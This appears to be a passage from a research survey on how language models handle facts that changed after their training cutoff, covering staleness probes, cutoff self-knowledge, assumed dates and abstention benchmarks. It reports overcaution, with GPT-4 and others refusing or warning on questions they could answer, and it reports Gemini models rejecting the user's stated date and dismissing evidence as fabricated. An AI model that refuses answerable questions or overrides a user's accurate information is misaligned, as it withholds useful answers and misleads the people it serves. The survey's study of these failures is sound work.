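| Stable-correct | No | The correct one | 279 | 1.12 |
| Anachronism | No | A holder who left before the cutoff | 130 | |
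| Stale recall | Yes | A holder who left before the cutoff | 190 | 1.99 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | 165 | |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list of holders | 864 | 2.93 |

Llama-2 gave another 1,611 wrong answers about facts that had not changed. The researchers used these answers for training but did not analyse them separately. The other 272 answers were excluded or didn't fit any class.

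Only the obsolete-current answers are outdated in the sense used here. The table follows the sorting procedure in the paper's appendix because the main text describes stale recall as naming someone who was the right answer during training.

### A probe for changed facts

The researchers trained a probe for each model to distinguish changed from unchanged facts, using the model's activations as it began its answer. They tested each probe on facts left out of its training. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because a probe could otherwise do well just by detecting a recent year in the question.

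The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.95 for Llama-2. Eleven other methods, based on uncertainty, correctness or features of the output such as its length, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 over the six models. Their best single result was 0.75, for a probe of uncertainty on the smallest model, but its margin of error was 0.12.

This comparison favours the new probes, because they were trained on examples labelled as changed or unchanged and the other methods were not. Another kind of probe trained on these labels averaged 0.82. The results are good evidence that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a fact has changed, but they don't show what the successful probes detected.

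### What independence from uncertainty means

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Elbadry and colleagues trained one probe for change, one for uncertainty and one for correctness, and concluded that the score for change is independent of the other two. A model could therefore be very sure or very unsure of an answer, and the score for change could be high or low in either case.

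The best evidence for this is that the scores for change and uncertainty were only weakly correlated. The correlation was at most 0.20 in absolute value, and it was positive in some models and negative in others.

Two of the other tests are only weak evidence that the probe for change measures something independent of uncertainty and correctness. The researchers found that the probes' weights pointed in almost perpendicular directions, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, even two random directions are usually almost perpendicular. They also removed the directions for uncertainty and correctness from the activations and retrained the probe for change, which altered its AUROC by at most 0.001. But the same test on uncertainty and correctness also altered the AUROC very little, by at most 0.008, even though those two scores are clearly related, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.40.

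A model's confidence in an answer may still be largely unrelated to whether the answer has changed, because confidence mostly reflects what the model has read. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found something similar for common misconceptions, which models pick up from people and repeat confidently. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, while probes trained to detect correctness reached 0.77 to 0.92.

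Probes for correctness may be less reliable at detecting outdated answers than misconceptions. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true. A model that names Starmer is recalling something it learned correctly, so its internal states may show no sign of error.

A score that is independent of uncertainty also isn't necessarily a sign that the answer has changed. A probe that detected only whether a question was about a coach or an owner, and about 2023 or 2026, might be just as independent of uncertainty.

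### Entropy and the answers a threshold misses

Token entropy was close to chance at finding changed facts, with an average AUROC of 0.53 over the six models. This seems to conflict with the average entropies in the table, which were higher for stale recall (1.99) and fabricated names (2.93) than for correct answers about unchanged facts (1.12).

The likely explanation is that the AUROC compares all changed facts with all unchanged ones, and the models got most of both wrong. Llama-2 answered about 86% of the questions about unchanged facts incorrectly. If its 1,611 unclassified wrong answers had the same entropy as fabricated names, and its anachronisms and obsolete-current answers had the same entropy as stale recall, average entropy would be 2.66 for changed facts and 2.62 for unchanged ones. This calculation is rough because it uses questions about all years, but it shows how entropy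 can differ between kinds of answer and still be almost useless for detecting change.

Elbadry and colleagues also tested entropy as a filter for stale recall. With a threshold at the 80th percentile, the filter missed 55% of stale answers. The miss rate ranged from 37% for Llama 3.1 to 72% for Qwen 2.5, but the Qwen figure is unreliable because the model gave only 18 stale answers.

On average, the models were more confident in 31% of their stale answers than in the median correct answer. That is a lot of confident errors, but the figure would have been 50% if the models had been equally sure of both kinds of answer. If entropy were roughly normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds, 31% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64. Entropy therefore contains some information about whether an answer is stale or is correct and stable.

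The difference may have nothing to do with time, though. A model that names a coach who had left before its cutoff probably knew little about the club, whereas the correct answers are by definition ones the model knew. The paper gives no average entropy for obsolete-current answers, which were right at the cutoff. Their entropy could well be closer to 1.12 than to 1.99, in which case a threshold would miss even more of them.

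### The same question to models with different cutoffs

To check that the probe wasn't just reacting to the question, Elbadry and colleagues gave identical prompts about facts that had changed between two models' cutoffs to both models. For example, if a company got a new chair in 2023, the change came after Llama-2's cutoff of September 2022 but before Qwen 2.5's cutoff of June 2024, so Llama-2's probe should give a higher score than Qwen's.

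Across twelve pairs of models, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8% of comparisons. In the seven pairs for which the paper gives the figure, the result was reversed, with only the later model's probe indicating a change, in at most 0.2% of cases.

This rules out some explanations based on the question. If both probes detected only that the question was about a coach, or that the post usually changes hands quickly, we would not expect the earlier model to score higher so consistently. The researchers go further and conclude that it rules out every such explanation, because the kind of post, the subject and the year were the same for both models.

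But each model also had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. The year in the question could be after one model's cutoff and before the other's. Suppose the question about the company's chair refers to early 2024. Llama-2's probe may have learned to give high scores to questions about 2024, and Qwen's to give low ones. The probes would then pass the test without detecting anything about the chair.

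### Shortcuts the probe could be using

A probe can easily pick up an accidental feature of its data. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a case from MedHallu, a set of medical answers used to study hallucinations. GPT-4 wrote the pairs of answers with the reference answer in view, so a direction computed from those pairs reflects how closely the text matches the reference rather than whether the model is hallucinating.

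The table lists what Elbadry and colleagues' probe might be detecting and how far their controls address each possibility.

| Possible shortcut | Relevant control | Does it rule the shortcut out? |
|---|---|---|
| Particular facts seen in training | Separate facts for testing | Yes in the main test, but probably not in the test with two models |
| The name of a past holder | Comparison of stale recall with anachronisms | Yes, as the only explanation |
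| The kind of post or its typical tenure | Same question to two models | Yes, as the only explanation |
| Whether the year is after the cutoff | Only later years in the main test | Yes in the main test, but not in the test with two models |
| How long after the cutoff the year is | None | No |
| The kind of post or its tenure, combined with the year | None | No |

The first row compares Llama-2 with Qwen on 985 questions, but the researchers set aside only a fifth of the facts, or about 700 questions, for testing. Some of the 985 questions must therefore have been about facts used to train the probes, unless the researchers trained separate probes for this comparison.

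The last two rows matter most. In a made-up example, half the questions are about coaches and half about owners, and 80% of the coaches but only 20% of the owners have changed. A probe that could only distinguish coaches from owners would have an AUROC of 0.80, and one that could also distinguish 2023 from 2026 would score higher. So scores like the observed 0.83 to 0.95 don't require any information about the particular coach or owner.

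The results also suggest that the year may help. The three models with cutoffs in 2022 and 2023 had AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.95, and the three with a cutoff in June 2024 had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.85. When the cutoff is earlier, the questions cover more years after it, so the year better predicts whether a fact has changed. The difference could also be because the models with later cutoffs had fewer changed facts to learn from.

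Limiting the questions to years after the cutoff lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average. The effect of the year could be larger than this drop, which Elbadry and colleagues treat as an upper bound, because a probe can still use the difference between one year and four years after the cutoff.

#### Controls that would help

The simplest missing control is a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the question's text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) made this kind of comparison for probes that detect which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time and text-only classifiers about 62%. If a text-only classifier performed nearly as well as Elbadry and colleagues' probe, there would be little reason to think the probe detects anything specific to the model's knowledge. Testing within one kind of post and a single year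 would also remove the two remaining shortcuts.

The test with two models could use questions about a year after both cutoffs, such as 2026. That year would be further from the older model's cutoff, so its probe might give higher scores for that reason alone. Researchers would therefore need to include posts whose holder hasn't changed since before either cutoff. If the probes detect what each model knows, the difference between the two scores should be larger for posts that changed hands between the cutoffs than for these unchanged posts.

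A positive result would not show that a model can detect changes missing from its training data. The older model might contain signs that a chair was likely to leave, while the newer one was trained on text about the successor, which gives less reason to expect another change soon.

### Competition between holders

Elbadry and colleagues also tested whether the information affects the models' answers. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for stable, correct answers from those for stale recall, using only questions about heads of government. Removing this direction from the activations changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2, 4% of the answers from Gemma 2 2B, 8% from Llama 3.1 and 9% from Mistral. The models therefore seem to make little use of this direction when they answer.

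Adding a large amount of the direction had more effect. The stale name became less likely in all five models tested, and the current holder's name gained some ground, though the gain was close to zero in Llama-2. In three of the five models, correct names became less likely relative to those of past holders, which should not have happened if the direction represented only staleness. Fabricated names also became less likely in four of the models.

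Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects competition between holders, meaning how much weight the model gives to other names for the post. This is much weaker than finding a sign that the answer is out of date. A post with many past holders is likely to have more competing names and is also more likely to have changed hands since the cutoff. Competition could therefore help predict a change even if the model has no information about it.

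Niwa and colleagues found clearer evidence of such competition in questions about years covered by the models' training data. They took a model's representation of a subject from a question about one year and inserted it into the same question about another year. The name that was right for the first year became more likely and the name that was right for the second became less likely, while the probabilities of other holders' names hardly changed.

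### Related evidence from other studies

No one appears to have replicated Elbadry and colleagues' experiment or published a reply to it yet. Several studies have similarly found that a model can contain information that its answer does not reflect. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations from a model's activations, but that altering the activations did not correct the hallucinations.

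Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, gave models text that conflicted with what they had learned. The models often mentioned the passage of time when a fact had changed, and almost never when it was stable, but this rarely affected their final answers. Smaller models seldom detected the conflict, while larger ones detected it but failed to act on it. Prompting the models to consider whether a fact could change made them mention change more often but didn't make their answers more accurate. Because the conflicting text was in the prompt, the models didn't have to detect the change from memory.

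Models can act on information about change if it is explicit enough. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, showed models 50 old recommendations, each with a date when it still applied and another when it no longer did. Changing only the date had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in at least 47. A model answering from memory after its training cutoff usually has no such end date.

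## Whether models know their own cutoff and how much time has passed

To lower its confidence in an old answer by the right amount, a model has to know both its training cutoff and the current date. For example, a model that was 95% sure that Starmer was prime minister at its May 2026 cutoff should be about 74% sure in early December. If the model assumes that it is still May, its confidence stays at 95%. If it knows today's date but thinks its cutoff was May 2025, it allows for a year and a half instead of six months, and its confidence falls to 45%. In general, a model is too doubtful if it places its cutoff too early, and too confident if it places its cutoff too late or thinks the current date is earlier than it is.

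A model can't have learned the query date in training, because its parameters stay fixed afterwards. Models often get their cutoff wrong too, even though it depends only on text they have read.

### Why the cutoff is hard to learn

People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so training data contains little about the last months before its cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases of the form "In 2015" in the training text of OLMo 2, a family of open models whose data are public. The cutoff was December 2023, but the most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second.

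They also asked two OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring events, such as which city most recently hosted the Summer Olympics. The base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gave the answer that was correct at their cutoff for only 4% of the prompts and an older one for 81%. After instruction training, 25% of the replies were correct as of the cutoff, though the models declined to answer more than half of the prompts. A model that estimated its cutoff from the latest events in its answers would often place it years too early.

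Old text also ends up in new training data. *LLMLagBench* cites *Dated Data* for two causes: recent web crawls contain a lot of outdated content, and developers fail to remove all the duplicates. Ordinary training gives a model no information about which of two conflicting pages is newer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as treating all their training data as if it came from the same time.

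*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer's stated cutoff may cover only the main stage of training. Developers then collect people's ratings of the model's replies for further training, and these ratings can contain a little information about later events.

Instruction training can also make a model worse at dating what it knows. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, Herel, Mikolov and colleagues (2024) put different dates in front of descriptions of more than 8,000 news events and checked which date a model gave the highest probability. The base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B chose the right year for 55% of the events, while the instruction-tuned version did so for 44%.

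### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

LLMLagBench estimates a model's cutoff from 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025, about seven per week. One question asks for the date of the actor Adan Canto's death, which nobody could have known beforehand. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and an algorithm looks for dates when the average score changes abruptly. The table compares these dates with the stated and self-reported cutoffs of six models.

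| Model | Stated by the developer | Reported by the model | Measured drops in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
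| GPT-OSS 120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Developers had stated a cutoff date for 23 of the 35 models. Six of these models reported the same date. The other 17 reported an earlier one, and at least nine of them were more than a year too early.

Some of these dates may come from other models. Models from Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI reported a cutoff of October 2023, which is GPT-4o's stated cutoff. For xAI's Grok-4, that was more than a year too early. Text by or about ChatGPT is common on the web, so a model could learn from it what cutoff a chatbot usually gives. LLMLagBench doesn't test this explanation. For GPT-OSS, it suggests that either instruction training made the model very cautious or the model is poor at assessing its own knowledge.

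If Grok-4 used October 2023, the cutoff it reported, it would lower its confidence too much. In November 2025, a year after the cutoff its developer states, confidence in the holder of a two-year post should have fallen from 95% to about 58%. Counting from October 2023 would lower it to about 34%. Both figures assume that the model has today's date and uses it, which is a separate problem.

#### More than one drop

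Many models had two drops in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. The researchers suggest that such models were first trained with an early cutoff and then given selected newer data.

The dates of the first drops cast some doubt on this explanation. At least 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, had a drop in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month. The questions may get harder at that point, or the public web text that all developers use may get scarcer. The date of the last drop varies much more from model to model, so it is a better estimate of when a model's knowledge ends.

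Even the last drop in a model's score can mislead if the model has learned to decline questions about events after a certain date, since it then scores zero whether or not it knows the answer. Paleka and colleagues give a possible example. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, replied that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they had met on 15 November.

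Paleka and colleagues can't confirm that GPT-4o had learned about the meeting. In October, newspapers were already discussing a November visit, so the model might have guessed the date. Either way, changing the cutoff in the prompt changed which questions the model would answer. A model's assumed cutoff can therefore affect how cautiously it answers, even if that date is wrong.

#### A model that reported two cutoffs

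For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked Claude models for their cutoff every day for 30 days in September and October 2026, using the ordinary chat interface. Claude Sonnet 5 answered January 2026 on 23 days, the end of August 2026 on six days, and both dates on one day.

By 20 September, one of the six days, a model that started out 95% sure who held a two-year post should have been about 69% sure if its knowledge ended in January and 92% sure if it ended in August.

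But the two dates may not have come from the same model. Vasilyev was also collecting Sonnet 5's judgments of government policies, and on the days it reported August, its comments were about 16% longer and it rated proposed reforms as having smaller effects. On 22 September it reported January again, and for that day its comments went back to their usual length. Vasilyev suspects the service was running a different model or configuration under the same name.

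Claude Opus 5 gave its cutoff as "end of May 2026" every day, including five days when its judgments were much more neutral than usual. Anthropic's system prompt gives Opus 5 the same date, so the consistent answers are weak evidence that the model could work out its cutoff without being told.

### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

Asking a model for its cutoff tests only whether it can name a date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares what models know about each period with what they claim to know about it. Its test, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: monthly figures such as inflation and mortgage rates, share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions.

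Each model first had to choose the right value from four options, or three for interest rate decisions. A separate question listed every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" followed by a best guess, so the model's choice showed both its answer and whether it claimed to know it.

Many monthly figures barely change, so a model could often be right by repeating the previous month's value. To measure knowledge, the researchers left out figures that could be guessed this way and gave equal weight to interest rate rises, cuts and holds. That left 1,340 facts, on which a model that guessed would score about 27%.

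#### Underclaiming

GPT-5 answered 76% of the 1,340 controlled facts correctly and claimed to know 38% of all 2,226 facts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The first two columns of the table use the controlled facts for both measures, with the percentages claimed as known calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Model | Answered correctly | Claimed to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when claiming not to know |
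|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

Some of the correct answers were also lucky guesses. If GPT-5 guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 67% of the facts. It still claimed to know too few, but by about 22 percentage points rather than 38.

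Part of what remains depends on what "know" means. The model had to pick from four values, and recognising a number is easier than recalling it. For example, GPT-5 claimed not to know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 but chose the correct $55.51. If it was 60% sure of that option, "I do not know" followed by a best guess is a fair description. Its claims did track its reliability, since it was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know and 61% when it didn't.

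GPT-5's caution also varied with the type of fact. It got 59% of the share prices right but claimed to know only 5% of them, while for interest rate decisions all four models' claims were much closer to their accuracy. A share price from 2006 can't go out of date, so doubt about it has nothing to do with how much time has passed. Caution about an answer that can change may also reflect a reluctance to claim to know certain kinds of fact.

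#### Overclaiming after the boundary

Qian and colleagues dated the end of a model's knowledge to the last quarter for which its accuracy was more than halfway from chance to its 2015–2020 level. They dated the end of its claimed knowledge to the last quarter for which it claimed to know facts more than half as often as it did for 2015–2020.

GPT-5's knowledge and its claims of knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which agrees with its stated cutoff of September 2024. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o, the claims ended one quarter after the knowledge did. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. Two small Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but got only 36 to 37% right.

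The measured lag depends on the threshold. When the researchers set the threshold at a third instead of a half, GPT-4o's lag grew from one quarter to six, while Llama's stayed at six to seven.

GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o nevertheless disclaimed knowledge of at least 96% of the facts from after their knowledge cutoffs, compared with 78% for Llama. This is encouraging, but the questions made it fairly easy. A question about inflation in June 2025, for example, includes a date that a model can compare with its cutoff. A model might disclaim every fact dated 2025 and still give an old answer to an undated question such as "Who is the prime minister?", as if its cutoff were today.

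A model that underclaims facts from before its cutoff has too little confidence in correct answers, which is unhelpful but doesn't mislead anyone. If it overclaims facts from after its cutoff, it places the cutoff too late, and lowering its confidence based on that date doesn't lower it enough.

#### Different cutoffs for different subjects

LLMLagBench found that Llama 3.3's knowledge of news events extended to September 2023, more than two years later than its knowledge of financial figures in FinDendro. This is probably because thousands of articles cover a major news event, while few repeat the average mortgage rate for a particular month.

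This matters for discounting because a model's knowledge of a minor official may end as early as its knowledge of mortgage rates. At the end of 2024, the right confidence that an official still held a two-year post would be about 51% if the model's knowledge of that post ended in September 2023, but only 17% if it ended in June 2021. A single official cutoff, even a correct one, isn't enough to determine which figure applies.

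Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the cutoff on the task they care about. *HindsightBench* (2026) does this for decisions set at a past date, and a full audit of a mid-priced commercial model costs $19 to $30. Chatbot users have no such measurement for their own questions.

### The year a model assumes

A model that isn't told the date must still write as if it were some particular time. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the year a model assumes in two ways. The first uses verb tense. A model will probably continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". The implied year is the first one for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. The second is to ask the model for the year and average its answers over ten prompts.

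The implied year forms during the main stage of training. In 13 base models, it differed from the training cutoff year by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the method used in *Dated Data*. This accuracy is surprising, given how poorly OLMo 2 did on questions about recent events. Years and verb tenses appear together in far more sentences than the name of any recent prizewinner, so a model has much more text to learn the pattern from.

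The stated year comes from later training. Before instruction training, the smaller OLMo 2 model gave different years for different prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards it answered 2023 every time, and the average probability it assigned to its answer rose from 6% to 60%.

To find out where the stated year came from, the researchers changed the instruction training text. When they added 200 to every number between 1000 and 9999, the model gave the year as 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022. When they removed all examples containing years, it consistently gave 2021. Most of the consistency therefore came from learning to follow instructions, and the particular year depended on the dates in the examples.

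After instruction training, both years were usually within a year of the cutoff. A model that treats such a year as the current one allows for almost no time since its cutoff. Even if it had learned exactly how often prime ministers change, it could still assign a 95% probability to Starmer being prime minister in December.

Models can even respond as if the present were earlier than their own cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a September 2025 post by the programmer Simon Willison about Nano Banana, Google's image model. When asked about events in December 2024, the model answered that this date was still in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

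### Models that reject the current date

Models don't always accept the current date when told it. The best-known case is Gemini 3, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet access at first.

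Gemini 3 rejected Karpathy's statement that the year was 2025, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. He showed it news articles and images from that year, but it dismissed them as fabricated. He wrote in a post that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". It accepted the date only once it could search the web.

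Other users have reported similar behaviour from Google's models:

- On 29 March 2025, Gemini 2.5 insisted that it was May 2024 and called a screenshot showing the real date "hypothetical", according to *Time craziness from the past*, a post on Google's developer forum.
- In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model noticed dates from 2025 while working on a script and put them down to an error in the user's system clock.
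- In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user was converting a website with Google's coding tool when the model offered to add references for some of the site's claims. The links it supplied didn't work. It later explained that it had taken 2026 for the future.
- *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the model's reasoning while it edited a non-fiction newsletter. The model decided to treat the text as fiction because it was set in 2025.

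These are anecdotes, and people post about the most striking failures, so they don't show how often models reject the date. All of them concern one company's models, and newer versions may behave differently. But they show that a model can keep assuming the wrong year after the user tells it the date. A model that assumes it is 2024 can treat an article from 2025 as a trick rather than as evidence that time has passed.

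### Putting the date in the prompt

Developers can supply the current date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 models get the date this way. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 gives both the current date and the training cutoff, so the model can work out how much time has passed and lower its confidence accordingly.

Some prompts also correct individual answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the prompt for Anthropic's Claude chatbot stated that Donald Trump was president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. The model's knowledge ended in November 2024. A statement like this corrects one important answer but doesn't indicate that others may be outdated.

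#### What a date changes

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether a system prompt can change the year a model assumes. They used prompts with the words "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. Their main model was a version of the smaller OLMo 2 that they had trained with such a prompt. It stated the year in the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses implied that year in only 1.7%. Without that training, the rates were 50.7% and 1.4%.

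Other models varied widely. Qwen 3.5 9B and 27B both always gave the year from the prompt, but the 9B version's verb tenses matched that year only 1.1% of the time. The 27B version's tenses matched in 53.3% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested.

The two years seem to depend on different processes inside a model. In the larger OLMo 2 model, the researchers could change the verb tense by altering a single direction in the activations at the position of the year, but they found no comparable mechanism for the stated year. In the smaller model, they could change either one by editing the parameters directly, and the other barely changed.

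The 1.7% probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary use. Most of the test years were decades or centuries from the 2023 cutoff, whereas people usually ask questions within a few years of it. The implied year was always between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched at most 12 of the 351 test years. Of the eight years for which the paper gives separate results, only 2029 falls within the decade after the cutoff, and for that year the verb tenses matched the prompt.

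#### What this suggests about confidence

If a date in the prompt changes the year a model states but not the tense it uses, it might also change some measures of confidence and not others. A model told that it is December 2026 might add a caveat when it names Starmer, or state a lower confidence, while the token probability of "Starmer" stays the same. But van Adrichem and colleagues measured verb tenses, not confidence in answers that can go out of date, and the date could affect one without affecting the other. The T5 models that Dhingra and colleagues trained on news did become less confident in their answers when the prompt gave a later year.

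FinDendro provides some indirect evidence. Qian and colleagues asked models to predict each figure, first without a date and then with an instruction to assume it was the last day of the month before. With the date, the share of facts GPT-5 claimed to already know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama 3.3's share fell from 63% to zero with no loss of accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 37% to 46%.

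In this experiment, giving the models a date changed what most of them claimed to know but not which answers they chose. The instruction partly explains this, because a model told to answer as if it were May 2023 should say it doesn't know June's inflation figure, even if it can recall it. The dates were also in the past, so the models had to ignore information they had learned. With a date after its cutoff, a model instead has to allow for changes it hasn't learned about, and nothing it has learned contradicts the old answer.

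## Warnings, refusals and outdated answers given without a caveat

People who use a chatbot don't see token probabilities and rarely ask for a confidence rating, so they have to judge an answer by its wording. Asked in December 2026 who the British prime minister is, a model with a May 2026 cutoff could reply in four ways:

- **Plain answer:** "The prime minister is Keir Starmer."
- **Specific caveat:** "It was Keir Starmer in May 2026, but recent prime ministers have lasted only about two years, so someone else may hold the post by now."
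- **Standard warning:** "As of my last update, the prime minister was Keir Starmer. My information may be out of date."
- **Refusal:** "I don't have access to current information, so I can't answer that."

The type of reply is evidence that an answer has changed only if the model gives it more often when the answer has changed than when it hasn't. If a model adds the standard warning to every answer that could go out of date, the warning doesn't show which ones have. A specific caveat is useful even if the model always adds one, because its content differs from answer to answer. A refusal withholds the old name, even though that name is about 74% likely to be right given the information available to the model.

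Most studies count caveats, standard warnings and refusals together as abstention, which hides these differences.

### GPT-4's warnings in 2023

Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 their 322 SituatedQA questions, using a prompt that gave the model's training cutoff as September 2021 and the current date as 12 May 2023. They counted a reply as an abstention if it mentioned the cutoff or real-time information, even if it also gave an answer.

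GPT-4 abstained on 86% of the 322 questions, including 95% of the 157 whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and 79% of the rest. Before seeing GPT-4's reply, a reader would put the chance that an answer had changed at 49%. An abstention raises that chance only to about 53% (about 149 of 279 abstentions), while a plain answer lowers it to about 18%. Plain answers were therefore much more informative than abstentions, but GPT-4 gave only about 43 of them.

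All these changes happened before GPT-4's cutoff, so the model could have read about them. GPT-4 abstained somewhat more on questions whose answers had changed recently, perhaps because such answers change more often. The test doesn't show whether it abstained more on questions whose answers had changed again by May 2023. If the risk of change stayed the same after 2021, about 31% of the answers would have changed again by then.

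Zhang and Choi conclude that GPT-4 abstained more often than it needed to. The criticism is fair for its refusals but less so for its caveats, because every question in the set had an answer that could change, and most readers would want to know about a 31% risk.

Vu and colleagues found that ChatGPT refused only 16% of FreshQA's fast-changing questions, while GPT-4 refused 60%, although both had access to the current date. ChatGPT answered 105 questions and GPT-4 answered 50. If refusals earned no credit, about 92 of ChatGPT's answers and 32 of GPT-4's were wrong or outdated, though some of these probably came with a warning.

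### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with no definite answer, such as those that lack a necessary detail. To include outdated answers, it compared the FreshQA answer keys from 28 October and 18 December 2024. If an answer had changed between those dates, it labelled the question as one on which a model should abstain.

These labels don't suit every model. GPT-4o's stated cutoff is October 2023, so if an answer changed in mid-2024, the model has only the old one. If the new answer then stayed the same until December, the benchmark treats the question as answerable and counts a sensible warning as unnecessary. Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a version of the test in a UK government collection, recommends picking one answer key from before the model's cutoff and one from after it.

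A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. Its classifications matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample. However, its instructions included the label for whether the tested model should have abstained, which may have biased its classifications towards that label.

#### Results for outdated answers

The same Llama model was also tested. In the group of questions on outdated information, which includes FreshQA, it abstained on 95% of those that called for abstention, its highest score for any type of question. The figure was 74% on a smaller sample, and Inspect Evals got 76% for FreshQA alone.

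A model can get a high score of this kind by warning about everything. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a family of chat models built on Llama 3.1, at several stages of training. Training generally made the models abstain more often when they should, but on outdated information it also increased the share of abstentions that were unnecessary.

More accurate models tended to abstain less on FreshQA questions whose answers had changed, possibly because they had newer knowledge and less need to abstain. The scoring may also contribute, since a model that abstains on an answerable question can lose credit for accuracy.

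#### Reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason at length before answering reduced abstention by an average of 24 percentage points (reported as "24%" in the paper). The abstention rate fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for a reasoning model built on it, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B to 43% for its reasoning version. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer.

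These averages cover all types of question, most of which have nothing to do with time. Not all reasoning models abstain less, since OpenAI's o1 abstained 66% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 69%. Both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more often when a system prompt stated a cutoff and described when to abstain.

### Models of late 2025 and 2026

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three commercial models with their own method for training models to abstain. Wizwand's benchmark results page, *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA*, lists the FreshQA scores. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 100 questions, 56 labelled as having changed answers and 44 as answerable. The table shows what a reader could infer from each model's replies, calculated from these counts.

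| Model | Abstained, answer changed | Abstained, answerable | Chance of change after an abstention | Chance of change after a plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 of 56 | 12 of 44 | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 of 56 | 6 of 44 | 77% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 | 11 of 56 | 0 of 44 | 100% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained with TIAR | 40 of 56 | 21 of 44 | 66% | 41% |

Before seeing a reply, a reader would put the chance that the answer had changed at 56%. An abstention from any of the commercial models was therefore more informative than one from GPT-4 in 2023. An answer without a caveat from GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 was only weak evidence that the answer was still current, because both models also gave such answers to most of the questions whose answers had changed.

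The labels may make the newer models look worse than they are. AbstentionBench's default labels mark changes from late 2024, and models released a year later may have learned the new answers in training. If Pan and colleagues used those labels, some of Gemini 3's 45 plain answers to changed questions may have been correct. The sample also contains far more changed answers than a random selection from FreshQA would, so the percentages in the last two columns don't apply to ordinary use.

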